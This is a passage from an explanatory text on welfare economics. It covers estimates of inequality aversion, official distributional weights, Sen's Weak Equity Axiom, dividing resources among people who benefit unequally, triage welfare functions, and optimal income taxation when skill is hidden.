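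The average has a standard error of only 0.12, and a repeat with 183 students in 2020 gave almost the same result. But that precision applies only to this kind of student and question. When the inequality was between the present and the future, the average was 2.0 if the environment was getting worse and 1.4 if it was improving. Venmans and Groom also discarded about a quarter of the answers as inconsistent, including any refusal to close one square metre in the less green region to spare ten pitches in the greener one. Maximin requires that refusal, so the average excludes the most inequality-averse answers by design.

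*Inequality Aversion for Climate Policy* (Del Campo, Anthoff and Kornek, 2024) is the widest review, covering 435 estimates of η from 24 studies. Some studies used surveys, while others inferred η from what governments do. One way to infer it is to find the η that would make a country's actual taxes the best available, given that higher taxes discourage work. Another is to assume that the tax system takes an equal amount of wellbeing from everyone. Under that assumption, a flat-rate tax implies an η of 1, and a progressive tax implies a higher η.

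Del Campo and colleagues found that estimates from national taxes and income distributions mostly lie between 1 and 2, while estimates from foreign aid and from transfers between identified people usually lie below 1. They found little support for values above 3. Estimates did not visibly differ between real and hypothetical choices. They suspect that people care more about inequality at home than abroad and are less generous when they can see who loses.

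The foreign-aid figures are especially uncertain. Del Campo and colleagues used reports that an average of 79% of aid went missing before it reached its recipients, and obtained values between 0.52 and 0.74 for donors to education in Zambia. But the donors may not have known about these losses. Even if they did, giving shows only that they accepted a loss of that size, and they might have accepted a larger one.

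Inferring η from policy also assumes that the policy is a good one, which Del Campo and colleagues call "a heroic assumption", since taxes also reflect who holds political power. A government that used the lower values for foreign aid would give less weight to a poor foreigner than to an equally poor citizen, although many people think that everyone's interests should count equally. The evidence also comes almost entirely from rich countries. The welfare function in the review depends only on people's consumption and ignores their needs, so it gives no guidance on how much to favour a worse-off person who also benefits less from resources.

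These figures are useful for checking a choice of η, although they do not identify a correct one. A designer who picks 0.5 should be able to explain why it is lower than most tax systems imply, and one who picks 5 should be able to explain why it is higher than nearly all published estimates.

### Unequal income and unequal wellbeing

An η estimated from choices about income combines the declining value of extra income with any priority given to people with low wellbeing. Venmans and Groom say their method cannot separate the two.

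They also show how the two combine. Suppose wellbeing depends on income through an Atkinson-type curve with parameter *c*, and the welfare function applies a second such curve, with parameter *w*, to wellbeing. The overall aversion to unequal income is then

η = c + w − cw

If wellbeing is proportional to the square root of income, *c* is 0.5. A utilitarian (*w* = 0) then has an η of 0.5, and someone with *w* = 2 has an η of 1.5.

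Confusing these parameters leads to double counting. Suppose a survey about incomes gives an η of 1.5, so a pound counts 2.8 times as much for someone half as rich. An analyst who forgets that this weight already includes the declining value of income might multiply by another 1.4 to allow for it. The pound would then count 4 times as much, as if η were 2.

Another mistake is to convert incomes to wellbeing and then use the survey's η as *w*. If the survey gives 0.8 and *c* is 0.5, the correct *w* is 0.6. Using 0.8 instead raises the overall η to 0.9, so the function is more averse to inequality than the respondents were. But if the survey gives 1.5, the correct *w* is 2, and using 1.5 lowers the overall η to 1.25. The error therefore doesn't always favour the poor.

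The formula works only when *c* is below 1. At higher values, the curve gives negative numbers for wellbeing, which an Atkinson function cannot take as inputs. The analyst then has to add a constant, which means deciding what level of income makes life neutral. The overall η will then vary with income.

### Official weights in 2026

*The Green Book 2026*, the UK Treasury's guide to assessing public spending proposals, sets the weight on a group's gains as the ratio of the national median income to the group's median income, raised to the power 1.3. Analysts must first adjust both incomes for household size and composition. A group with half the national median has a weight of 2.46, and a group with twice the median has a weight of 0.41. Analysts who use these weights must show the unweighted results alongside the weighted ones.

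The Treasury describes 1.3 as an estimate of how fast extra income loses value, based on a review of international evidence. In the notation above, it is a value for *c*, with *w* at zero. The weights are therefore utilitarian, and a minister who also wants to give priority to people with low wellbeing would need to add extra weight for them. The Treasury recognises that this reasoning does not extend to health. It discounts future health benefits at a lower rate than other benefits, because an extra year of life does not become less valuable as people get richer. An η for income is therefore a poor guide to how much weight the health of sicker people should get.

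HM Treasury multiplies the whole change in a group's income by one weight, which is accurate only for small changes. Suppose a policy doubled the incomes of people on £20,000 when the national median was £40,000. Each person's gain would count as £49,000 under the fixed weight, but as £31,000 under the Atkinson function with η = 1.3, which lowers the weight as income rises.

For comparisons between the present and the future, the Treasury uses a value of 1.0 instead of 1.3. Its *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* lists estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5 and calls this range plausible. If the number only measured how quickly extra income loses value to a person as they get richer, it should be the same in both settings.

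Applying weights also requires knowing who gains in the end. A new railway station might help low-income tenants until their rents go up, after which much of the benefit would go to landlords. A study for the Department for Transport, *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026), considers how benefits pass into other markets in this way.

In the United States, the equivalent guidance is Circular A-4, from the Office of Management and Budget. Its November 2023 revision let agencies use weights based on how much extra income is worth to people at different income levels, as *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) describes. The revision applied to proposed rules from March 2024, but the Office rescinded it in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

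Some governments also use an η in climate policy. Del Campo and colleagues report that the German Environment Agency uses a value of 1 when it estimates the harm from carbon emissions, as the UK government did in 2002. They found that researchers also use 1 more often than any other value, but rarely give much justification for it.

### From η to λ

A designer who has chosen an η but wants to use a variance penalty can set λ with the earlier approximation

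λ ≈ η/(2 × average)

With η = 1.3 and an average income of £35,000, λ is about 0.0000186 if incomes are in pounds and 0.0186 if they are in thousands of pounds. The right η also depends on what the variance measures. It is the overall η for a penalty on unequal income and *w* for a penalty on unequal wellbeing.

The designer has to repeat the conversion whenever the average changes. A fixed λ implies an η of 2 × λ × average, so the implied η doubles if the average doubles. If two people are at 16 and 4 and η is 1, the average is 10 and λ is 0.05. If both people's levels double to 32 and 8, λ should fall to 0.025, which gives a score of 16.4, close to the Atkinson equivalent of 16. With the old λ, the score is only 12.8, and the function would wrongly rank a world with both people at 14 higher.

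Inflation alone can cause this error. If prices and incomes both rise by 3% a year, nobody is better off, but after ten years an unchanged λ implies an η of 1.75 instead of 1.3. Measuring incomes in constant prices removes the error caused by inflation, but not the error caused by real growth.

If the options have very different averages, the designer can calculate λ for each option from its average. The ranking of the options is then the same whether amounts are measured in pounds or thousands of pounds.

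The approximation is poor at high values of η, so the designer can instead calculate λ by dividing the gap between the average and the Atkinson equivalent by the variance. For (16, 4) with η = 3, that gives 0.125 instead of 0.15. But even with the smaller λ, gains to the better-off person lower the penalised score, so the Atkinson function itself is safer at the values of η that the protected-income question tends to produce.

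For the Kolm–Pollak function, the matching λ is α/2, whatever the average. A designer who will accept a loss of at most L to one person can therefore set λ at ln 2/(2L), or about 0.35/L. If L is 7 units of wellbeing, λ is about 0.05. This value needs to change only if the unit of measurement or the largest acceptable loss changes.

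## Dividing resources among people who benefit from them unequally

A welfare function and its degree of inequality aversion determine how a resource is divided among people who benefit from it unequally. With mild aversion, people who benefit more from the resource still receive more of it, but extreme aversion can result in almost all of it going to someone who barely benefits.

### Sen's case and the Weak Equity Axiom

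Sen's disabled person, like Jeremy in the cake example, gets half as much wellbeing as someone else from the same resources, and so receives less under the utilitarian function. Sen calls a person in this position "doubly worse off".

Sen's objection concerns only disabled people who are worse off at the same income and also gain less from the next pound. Sen does not claim that all disabled people gain less from extra money. Sen also rejects the reply that we could redefine the scale so that a pound for the disabled person adds more "utility". "Utility" would then measure how important we think the pound is, instead of how well anyone's life goes.

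Sen (1974), in *Rawls versus Bentham*, turned the complaint into a principle, the Weak Equity Axiom. If one person would be worse off than another whenever the two had the same income, the axiom requires the best division of a fixed total to give that person at least as much income as the other. The utilitarian function violates the axiom if, for example, one person gets half as much wellbeing as the other from any given income. At equal incomes, an extra pound then adds half as much to the first person's wellbeing as to the second's, so moving money to the second raises total wellbeing.

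An earlier version, from 1973, required the worse-off person to get *more* income. The 1974 version is easier to satisfy, and a function can satisfy it even if it ignores capacity to benefit. For instance, minimising the Gini coefficient of incomes gives everyone the same income, which satisfies the 1974 version but, as Sen notes, not the 1973 version.

The philosopher James Griffin objected that the axiom is too strict, and Sen accepted the criticism of the 1973 version. The axiom applies no matter how slightly worse off the person is or how little extra income would help them. Suppose A starts with a wellbeing of 4 and B with 3.5, and they share 12 units of a resource. Each of the first five units a person receives adds 1 to their wellbeing. After that, each unit still adds 1 for A but only 0.1 for B. B is worse off whenever they have the same amount, so the 1973 version requires B to get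 more than six units. But B's sixth unit adds only 0.1 to B's wellbeing, and it would add 1 to A's. An Atkinson function gives B more than six units only if η is above 15. Even the 1974 version, which requires at least six for B, is hard to defend here.

However, Sen's case against the utilitarian function does not depend on the axiom. It requires only that being badly off gives a person some extra claim, which a large enough gain to someone else could outweigh.

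In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, the utilitarian economist Harsanyi (1975) equates having a "greater need" for a resource with getting more wellbeing from it. John Rawls had argued that favouring whoever benefits more treats the other person merely as a means. Harsanyi replies that nobody is using that person's body, abilities or property. The person only goes without something they had no prior right to. He adds that if denying one person a small benefit treats them as a means, denying another person a large benefit must do so even more.

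This answers Rawls's objection better than it answers Sen's. Someone can agree that the utilitarian division uses nobody as a means and still think a need is more urgent when the person who has it is already badly off.

### Solving the example of A and B

In the simpler example, A gets 2 units of wellbeing from each of the 12 units of resources, B gets 1, and neither has any other wellbeing. We apply an Atkinson function to their wellbeing, so η here is the parameter that the previous section called *w*, and survey estimates of aversion to unequal incomes do not measure it directly.

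Let *a* be the wellbeing a person gets from each unit and *x* the number of units that person receives. The next unit adds *a* to a person whose wellbeing is *ax*, and the function gives that gain a weight of (ax)^(−η). At the best division, *a* × (ax)^(−η) is the same for everyone who receives anything, because otherwise moving a little of the resource would raise the score. Rearranging gives each person's share:

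x is proportional to a^((1−η)/η)

The formula holds for any number of people. For A and B it gives:

| η | Units for A | Units for B | A's wellbeing | B's wellbeing | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian) | 12 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 9.9 | 7.0 | 17.0 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 8.8 | 7.6 | 16.4 |
| No limit (approaches maximin) | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 |

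When η is below 1, the person who benefits more still gets more. At η = 0.5, A receives twice as much as B and ends up with four times B's wellbeing, even though the function differs substantially from the utilitarian one. A turns each unit into more wellbeing, but A is also better off, so each gain in A's wellbeing has less weight. At η = 1 these two effects cancel exactly, and everyone gets the same amount however much their capacities differ. B gets extra units to make up for benefiting less only when η is above 1.

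The threshold stays at 1 when each further unit of resources adds less wellbeing than the last, as long as one person's wellbeing is always the same fraction of the other's from the same amount of resources. In Sen's case, an Atkinson function therefore satisfies the 1974 version of the axiom if η is at least 1 and the 1973 version if η is above 1. A designer who picks an η of 0.5 to protect people who benefit less still gives them smaller shares than the others.

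Functions that weight people by rank, by contrast, either make the two equally well off or give A everything. If the worse-off person's weight is more than twice the better-off person's, as with the Gini weights of 3 to 1, moving units to B raises the score until the two are equally well off, at 4 units for A and 8 for B. If the ratio is below 2, A gets all the units. A small change in the ratio, from 2.1 to 1.9, therefore takes away all eight of B's units.

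Equalising something other than wellbeing can also favour B. Sen proposes equalising *capabilities*, meaning what a person is able to do or be, partly because a disabled person with a cheerful disposition may have as much wellbeing as anyone else and would then get no extra help under a function of wellbeing. In *Equality of Capabilities and the Weak Equity Axiom*, Matsuyama studies two rules for dividing a good between two people. One minimises the difference between their capabilities, and the other maximises the capabilities they have in common. Both rules satisfy the 1974 version of the axiom. If one person needs twice as much of the good to reach the same capabilities, both rules give that person two thirds of it, the same share that maximin gives B.

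The two rules can divide a good differently when it expands the two people's capabilities in different directions. In another of Matsuyama's examples, the two people share 10 units, and the disadvantaged person gets 6.15 under the first rule and 5.71 under the second.

### How the budget changes the shares

With a variance penalty, the best division gives A

4 + 1/(9λ) units, up to a maximum of 12.

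To derive the formula, suppose A gets *x* units. The average wellbeing is then (12 + x)/2, and each person's wellbeing differs from it by (3x − 12)/2. Another unit for A raises the average by 1/2 and the penalty by (3λ/2)(3x − 12). The formula gives the *x* at which these two increases are equal. If λ is 1/72 or less, A gets everything. If λ is 1/36, A gets 8 units and B gets 4, as with the Atkinson function at η = 0.5.

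But the two functions agree only for this budget. With *R* units to share, the variance penalty gives A R/3 + 1/(9λ) units, or all of them if there are fewer than that. With λ at 1/36, the divisions are:

| Units to share | Variance penalty: A and B | Atkinson, η = 0.5: A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 and 0 | 4 and 2 |
| 12 | 8 and 4 | 8 and 4 |
| 24 | 12 and 12 | 16 and 8 |
| 48 | 20 and 28 | 32 and 16 |

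Doubling the budget from 12 to 24 cuts A's share from two thirds to a half under the variance penalty but doesn't change the Atkinson shares. This is because the variance penalty fixes the difference between A's wellbeing and B's at 1/(3λ), or 12 units here, while the Atkinson function fixes the ratio of A's wellbeing to B's at 2^(1/η). Like the variance penalty, the Kolm–Pollak function fixes the difference, at ln 2/α. With α = 0.1, A gets 6.3 units of the 12-unit budget, and the matching variance penalty, with λ = 0.05, gives A 6.2.

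An organisation that uses a variance penalty would therefore favour A more if it divided its annual budget month by month instead of all at once, unless it carried forward what each person had already received. If the monthly budgets were small enough, B would never get anything.

### Lower levels and smaller gains

A disability can lower someone's wellbeing without reducing how much that person gains from resources. Suppose that, before anyone divides the 12 units, A has a wellbeing of 10 and B has 4. The number of units B should get depends on how much each person gains per unit:

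| Gain per unit | Utilitarian | Atkinson, η = 1 | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gains 2, B gains 2 | Any number | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| A gains 2, B gains 1 | 0 | 6.5 | 10 |
| A gains 2, B gains 3 | 12 | 7.8 | 6 |

When both people gain 2 from each unit, moving a unit from one to the other leaves total welfare unchanged. Every function that satisfies the stricter transfer principle therefore gives B 7.5 units, which brings both to 19, however weak its inequality aversion. The choice of η or λ matters only when people differ in how much they gain from each unit.

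The second row is Sen's problem, where B is worse off and also gains less. Because B starts lower, the two get equal amounts when η is about 0.88 instead of 1. The usual order of the functions reverses in the third row, where B is worse off but gains more. B gets the most under the utilitarian function, because B continues to receive units after overtaking A.

Mark Stein, a legal scholar who defends utilitarianism, thinks that critics have exaggerated how often disabled people gain less from resources. Someone who cannot walk may gain far more from a wheelchair than a neighbour would from the money it costs. Maximising the utilitarian function then means spending on the disabled person until the money would do more good elsewhere. In the rarer cases where a disabled person would gain less, Stein sees nothing unfair in giving that person less.

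How often each case in the table occurs depends on the resource. Stein's reply is plausible for money spent on equipment or care, but less plausible for a treatment that works less well in patients who have another illness. The reply also doesn't answer Sen's objection of principle, which is only about what the utilitarian function implies when someone is worse off and gains less from the resource.

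### People who barely benefit

Now suppose that each unit of the resource adds 1 to A's wellbeing and only 0.01 to B's, and that neither has wellbeing from any other source. Maximin equalizes their wellbeing by giving B about 11.88 of the 12 units, which leaves each at about 0.12. Giving everything to A would put A at 12 and B at 0, so maximin gives up about 98% of the possible total wellbeing to raise B by about 0.12.

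Harsanyi gives a medical example of the same problem. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy and would recover fully. The second has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer with the drug. Maximin favours the second patient, who is worse off. Harsanyi thinks common sense, like utilitarianism, favours the first. In another of his cases, maximin would require funding a very expensive treatment that slightly helped one person with a severe intellectual disability, even if many others had to go without higher education to pay for it.

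The same difficulty arises for theories that give absolute priority to everyone below some threshold. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum holds that a society must bring every citizen up to a minimum level of certain capabilities. Stein (2009), in *Nussbaum*, objects that some people could not reach the minimum even with all of a society's resources, though more could always be done for them, so the priority would have no natural stopping point.

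Sen reports a theorem showing that we can't limit the damage by giving the worse-off person priority over one better-off person but not over many. The theorem covers any function that must rank every possible set of outcomes, and must rank any two using only people's wellbeing in those two. If such a function applies leximin to every conflict between two people, it must also apply leximin to conflicts of any size. It therefore ignores how many people lose, as well as how much each person gains or loses.

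Moderate inequality aversion does not always avoid the problem. With η = 2, the Atkinson function gives B 10.9 of the 12 units, which leaves A at 1.09 and B at 0.11. This happens because the example counts only wellbeing from the resource, so B is close to zero, where the Atkinson weights are very large. If each person already has a wellbeing of 10 from the rest of life, the same function gives everything to A unless η is raised to nearly 6. Maximin still gives B 11.88 units. Analysts should therefore apply an Atkinson function to people's whole wellbeing, not just to the benefits of one programme.

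Under the Kolm–Pollak function with α = 0.1, A gets everything whether or not we count the other wellbeing, because adding the same amount to both people's wellbeing does not change the function's rankings.

Harsanyi aimed his cases at maximin, and they count heavily against it. They do not show that the utilitarian function is right about Sen's disabled person, who gains half as much from each pound as the other person, rather than a hundredth as much. If both people start at 10 and there are 12 units to divide, an Atkinson function with η = 2 gives A everything when B gains a hundredth as much as A per unit. When A gains 2 per unit and B gains 1, it gives B 5.8 units.

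### When nobody knows who benefits more

So far we have assumed that whoever divides the resource knows how much each person benefits from it. The economist Abba Lerner argued in 1944 that someone who lacks this knowledge and wants to maximise total wellbeing should divide income equally.

Suppose, in the cake example, we know that one of two people benefits like John and the other like Jeremy, but not which is which. Giving each of them three slices produces a total of 45. Giving four slices to one and two to the other produces 47 if we guess right and 40 if we guess wrong. Either is equally likely, so guessing produces 43.5 on average, and equal division is better. A wrong guess lowers the total by more than a right guess raises it because each further slice adds less than the last.

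Friedman (1947), in *Lerner on the Economics of Control*, identifies five assumptions behind the conclusion:

- We can compare and add up different people's wellbeing.
- Each person's wellbeing depends only on that person's own income.
- When incomes are unequal, they are unrelated to people's capacity to benefit.
- Each extra unit of income adds less wellbeing than the last.
- The total amount of income does not depend on how we divide it.

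Lerner knew that the last of these assumptions is false, since people may produce less if they keep less of what they produce, and he accepted the need to balance equality against incentives.

Friedman also replaced the appeal to equal chances with a more rigorous proof. He divided people into groups whose members have the same capacity to benefit from income, though we can't identify these groups in practice. Since income is unrelated to capacity, every group has the same average income. Within a group, everyone benefits alike, so moving money from richer to poorer members raises the total benefit until all have the group's average. Doing this in every group gives everyone in the society the same income.

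After repairing the argument, Friedman rejected it as a foundation for equality. He argued that if capacity to benefit means anything, measuring it must at least be conceivable, and the same reasoning would justify inequality once it was measured. He imagined a test showing that a hundred Americans were such efficient "pleasure machines" that maximising total satisfaction would require giving each of them ten thousand times the income of the next most efficient person. (Beings with very large welfare ranges raise a similar problem.) Friedman doubted that Lerner would accept this, and concluded that equality is a more fundamental aim than total satisfaction.

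This is a strong objection to anyone who values equality only because of ignorance. In the cake example, the case for equal division disappears once we are more than 71% sure which person is John, because giving that person four slices then produces a higher expected total. A doctor with a diagnosis will often be more certain than that about which patient would benefit more.

Still, Lerner's argument is useful where good information is lacking. In *Utilitarian Arguments for Equality*, Page (1979) recommends presuming that people benefit equally from income unless there is strong evidence that they do not. Some classical utilitarians believed, with little evidence, that the rich had a greater capacity for enjoyment. A rule that rewards this capacity also gives people a reason to fake it. Page makes an exception for people with physical handicaps, who he thinks should get extra income, but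 maximising total utility does not support this if the money would do more for someone else. He suggests that people who did not know who they would turn out to be might give up some expected wellbeing to avoid the risk of being utterly miserable, which amounts to adding inequality aversion.

Adding inequality aversion also extends Lerner's conclusion to cases without diminishing returns. If we don't know which of two people is A and which is B, every division of the 12 units has the same expected total wellbeing, 18, so the utilitarian function ranks them all equally. But the expected score of an Atkinson function with any η above 0 is highest when each person gets 6 units.

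*Generalized Probabilistic Egalitarianism* (Thistle 2007) extends the approach to welfare functions other than the utilitarian one, to distributions with different averages, and to cases where some guesses about who benefits more are likelier than others. How much the analyst needs to know about individuals then depends on how fully we can measure and compare wellbeing.

### Triage and aversion that varies with the level of welfare

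Hospitals often have information about who would benefit from treatment, and during an emergency they may have to act on it. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) starts from a shift in which patients doctors prioritise. In normal times they often treat the sickest first, but under "crisis standards of care" they favour those most likely to survive. For example, New York State's 2015 guidelines for ventilators in a flu pandemic made saving the most lives the primary goal.

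In their basic example, two patients need one ventilator, which would multiply either patient's chance of survival by the same factor. For instance, it might raise the weaker patient's chance from 10% to 20%, or the stronger patient's from 50% to 100%. The stronger patient gets the ventilator under the utilitarian function, and the weaker one gets it under maximin. Under an Atkinson function applied to chances of survival, the stronger patient gets it if η is below 1, the weaker one gets it if η is above 1, and the two tie if η is 1. This ranking doesn't depend on the number of patients or ventilators, so no fixed η reproduces the shift that hospitals make in a crisis.

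Echenique and colleagues show that an obvious alternative, using the utilitarian function when overall welfare is below some level and maximin otherwise, can contradict itself. Suppose welfare below 40% counts as a crisis. If we assume there is a crisis and help the stronger patient, utilitarian welfare is the average chance of survival, 55%, so there is no crisis. If we assume there is no crisis and help the weaker patient, maximin welfare is the lowest chance of survival, 20%, so there is a crisis.

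Their solution is to make inequality aversion change gradually with welfare and to require the two to match. In the simplest version, welfare *v* on a scale from 0 to 1 satisfies

v = (1 − v) × average + v × lowest

When *v* is low, the average counts for almost everything, and as *v* rises, the worst-off person counts for more. Solving for *v* gives

v = average/(1 + average − lowest)

For the two patients, the results are:

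| Who gets the ventilator | Average chance | Lowest chance | Welfare *v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger patient | 55% | 10% | 0.38 |
| Weaker patient | 35% | 20% | 0.30 |

So the stronger patient gets the ventilator, and the contradiction has gone because each option has exactly one score.

With many patients of these two types, the best policy depends on the share who are vulnerable. If there are ventilators for half of all patients, the function gives a higher value to treating the vulnerable first when they make up less than about 19% of patients, and to treating the stronger first when the vulnerable share is larger. If there are ventilators for only a fifth of patients, the threshold falls to 15%.

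A tipping point can arise even if inequality aversion does not vary with welfare. A planner who always used 60% of the average plus 40% of the lowest level would switch when a sixth of patients were vulnerable, as long as there were enough ventilators for all the vulnerable patients but not for all the stronger ones. Under the new function, the tipping point moves with the supply of ventilators even within those limits.

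Both functions also favour the stronger patients whenever there are too few ventilators for all the vulnerable ones. At least one vulnerable patient then stays at 10% under every policy, so the lowest level is always the same and the functions rank policies by the average alone. A policy that treats nine in ten of the vulnerable patients therefore gets no credit for helping the worst off, which many doctors would find strange.

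Echenique and colleagues call the general family "Fan" functions, because the curves that join equally good outcomes spread or close like a fan as welfare changes. The triage version's main condition is that if an unequal outcome is better than an equal one, it stays better when everyone's level shrinks by the same proportion. Atkinson functions satisfy both this condition and its converse, because proportional changes never alter their rankings. The variance penalty and the Kolm–Pollak function satisfy the condition but not its converse. That is why the variance penalty gave A all of a budget of 6 but only half of a budget of 24. Triage calls for this pattern, though it looks perverse to someone worried about poverty.

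The converse family gives more priority to the worst off as welfare falls. Echenique and colleagues suggest the example of vaccination, where a planner might protect the most vulnerable people first and turn to efficiency once immunity is high. They also point to governments that shielded poor pupils during economic crises. Indonesia, for example, gave scholarships to the poorest students after the 1997 crash. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a utilitarian could support the same scholarships if poor children were the most likely to drop out and had the most to lose.

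Their example about income separates the views more clearly. Someone might prefer that two people earn $50,000 each than that one earns $95,000 and the other $25,000, because the person earning $25,000 is close to poverty. The same person might prefer $190,000 and $50,000 to $100,000 each, because then nobody is poor. No Atkinson function of income can fit both judgements, because doubling every income never changes its rankings. A fixed variance penalty, λ, cannot fit both either. With incomes in thousands of dollars, λ must be above 0.008 to favour the equal incomes in the first case and below about 0.004 to favour the unequal ones in the second.

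## When people differ in how much they can produce

In the examples so far, someone divides a fixed amount. If people also produce what they share, the choice of welfare function affects how hard each of them works. More aversion to unequal wellbeing can then make consumption more unequal.

Suppose Maya and Leo have the same preferences, but a unit of effort produces 2 units of consumption when Maya makes it and 1 when Leo does. Each person's wellbeing is

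ln(consumption) − effort²/2

so further consumption adds less and less, and further effort costs more and more. (Zero has no special meaning on this scale.) If both keep what they produce, both choose an effort of 1. Maya then consumes 2 and has a wellbeing of 0.19, while Leo consumes 1 and has −0.50.

### When the planner knows who is skilled

Suppose a planner knows both people's skills and decides how much each works and consumes. Extra consumption raises a person's wellbeing at a rate of 1/consumption, so the utilitarian sum is highest when both consume the same amount, *c*. Extra effort lowers a person's wellbeing at a rate equal to their current effort. The output it produces raises wellbeing at a rate of 2/*c* if Maya does the work and 1/*c* if Leo does, so Maya should work twice as hard, with effort of 2/*c* to Leo's 1/*c*. Total consumption, 2*c*, must equal total output, which is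 2 × 2/*c* + 1/*c*, or 5/*c*, so *c* is about 1.58.

Maya is worse off than Leo (−0.34 against 0.26) because she consumes the same amount but works twice as much. The utilitarian function leaves her worse off because she is good at producing, whereas it left Sen's disabled person worse off because that person got less wellbeing from income.

The table shows what happens as the planner becomes more averse to unequal wellbeing. It uses the Kolm–Pollak function because some wellbeing levels are negative. The last column is the difference between what Leo consumes and what he produces.

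| Rule, with skill known | Consumption: Maya, Leo | Effort: Maya, Leo | Wellbeing: Maya, Leo | Transfer to Leo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps their own product | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.19, −0.50 | 0 |
| Utilitarian | 1.58, 1.58 | 1.26, 0.63 | −0.34, 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Kolm–Pollak, α = 1 | 1.70, 1.38 | 1.18, 0.73 | −0.16, 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Maximin (equal wellbeing) | 1.77, 1.27 | 1.13, 0.79 | −0.07, −0.07 | 0.49 |

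To make the two equally well off, the planner gives Maya 39% more consumption than Leo, as compensation for working harder. An analyst who looked only at consumption would wrongly conclude that the utilitarian plan is perfectly equal and that each step towards equal wellbeing increases inequality.

Mirrlees noticed the reversal in the 1971 paper on income tax and called it "an interesting curiosity". In that model, everyone consumes the same amount under the utilitarian plan, and only people above a certain level of skill work. When Mirrlees added inequality aversion, the more skilled consumed more than the less skilled but were still worse off.

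According to Stern's *Optimum Taxation with Errors in Administration* (1982), Mirrlees found in 1974 that the best utilitarian plan makes wellbeing fall with skill if and only if leisure is a "normal" good, meaning that people want more of it as they get richer. Most people probably do. Output falls more when a skilled person takes an hour off, so the plan gives skilled people fewer hours off.

The planner could carry this out without forced labour by charging Maya a fixed 0.95, however much she earns. She would then choose an effort of 1.26. But the planner has to know that Maya is the skilled one, and she has an incentive to hide it.

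### When skill is hidden

A tax authority usually sees what people earn but not what they could have earned. Maya needs only half of Leo's effort to earn the same amount. Under the utilitarian plan above, she could therefore produce 0.63, as Leo does, and receive the same consumption, 1.58, which would raise her wellbeing from −0.34 to 0.41.

Under any tax schedule that applies to both of them, then, Maya must be at least as well off as Leo, and strictly better off if Leo works at all. The best a planner can do is to choose two combinations of earnings and consumption such that Maya only just prefers hers to Leo's. Solving the example with this constraint gives:

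| Rule, with skill hidden | Consumption: Maya, Leo | Effort: Maya, Leo | Wellbeing: Maya, Leo | Transfer to Leo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1.83, 1.08 | 1.09, 0.73 | 0.01, −0.19 | 0.35 |
| Maximin | 1.76, 0.95 | 1.13, 0.44 | −0.08, −0.15 | 0.51 |

Inequality aversion now favours the less skilled person again. Moving from the utilitarian function to maximin raises the transfer to Leo from 0.35 to 0.51, whereas the same move cut it from 0.95 to 0.49 when skill was known.

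Leo's consumption still falls under maximin, from 1.08 to 0.95, but he works much less. The planner holds down his earnings to make his combination of earnings and consumption unattractive to Maya. Earning less saves Leo a lot of effort but would save Maya only a little, so she has less to gain by passing as him, and the planner can take more from her. This amounts to taxing Leo's next unit of earnings at 21% under the utilitarian function and 58% under maximin. Maya's marginal rate is zero under both.

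A planner who cannot observe people's skill can also redistribute less. One of Mirrlees's calculations assumes a realistic spread of skills and no inequality aversion beyond the utilitarian function. In it, a planner who knew everyone's skill would give each person a consumption of 0.19 and let the least skilled 4.5% not work. If the planner could use only an income tax, someone who did not work would get 0.03, and practically everyone would work. Mirrlees had expected the analysis to support high tax rates and concluded that it did not, though the results depend heavily on the assumed spread of skills and on how people trade income against leisure.

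One remedy is to look for other evidence of skill. Mirrlees pointed out that a tax based on hours as well as earnings would reveal each person's wage and make the full-information plan possible again. He also mentioned IQ tests, reasoning that people might value a high score too much to fake a low one. Any such test will put some people in the wrong group, and Stern calculated how many mistakes a government should tolerate before switching to an income tax. With almost no inequality aversion (an η of 0.03), grouping people by skill was better until somewhere between 30% and 40% of them were in the wrong group. Guesswork would misplace 50%. With an η of 2 and a government that also had to raise revenue, the limit was below 10%. Mistakes do more harm under strong aversion because an unskilled person in the wrong group has to pay the skilled person's charge.

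### How the best income tax changes with η

In *Optimal Income Taxes, Transfers and Inequality for an Atkinson-Based Social Welfare Function*, Sattinger (2017) calculated the best income tax for a population with widely varying wages. The welfare function is an Atkinson function of wellbeing, which depends on after-tax income and leisure. The government raises the same net revenue in every case. The last column shows the Atkinson index of inequality in wellbeing, with η = 0.8 in every row so that the rows are comparable.

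| η used to design the tax | Average wellbeing | Production | Average tax rate | Inequality of wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.485 | 3.235 | 13.4% | 5.95% |
| 0.2 | 1.483 | 3.145 | 13.8% | 5.05% |
| 0.5 | 1.478 | 3.050 | 14.2% | 4.27% |
| 0.8 | 1.472 | 2.982 | 14.5% | 3.80% |

Raising η from 0 to 0.8 cuts production by nearly 8% but average wellbeing by less than 1%, because people who work less have more leisure. Reporting only the lost output would therefore greatly overstate how much redistribution lowers average wellbeing. The average tax rate rises only because the same revenue comes from a smaller output. The redistribution is reflected in marginal rates, which rise for everyone except people with the very lowest and very highest wages. Sattinger found that taxes designed for an η of 0.2 or 0.5 gave roughly the bottom 63% of workers higher after-tax incomes than the utilitarian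 tax did.

The tax that maximises welfare doesn't minimise inequality. For someone whose η is 0.5, the tax designed for 0.8 would reduce inequality further, from 2.80% to 2.49%, but the loss of wellbeing would outweigh that reduction. Sattinger's calculations stop at 0.8, so they don't cover the higher values that many surveys suggest.

The best tax also depends on more than inequality aversion. Stern found in *On the Specification of Models of Optimum Income Taxation* that the best marginal rate for a purely redistributive tax falls as people become more willing to trade goods for leisure. Two analysts with the same η can therefore recommend different taxes because they disagree about how people respond to taxation.

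### Circumstances and effort

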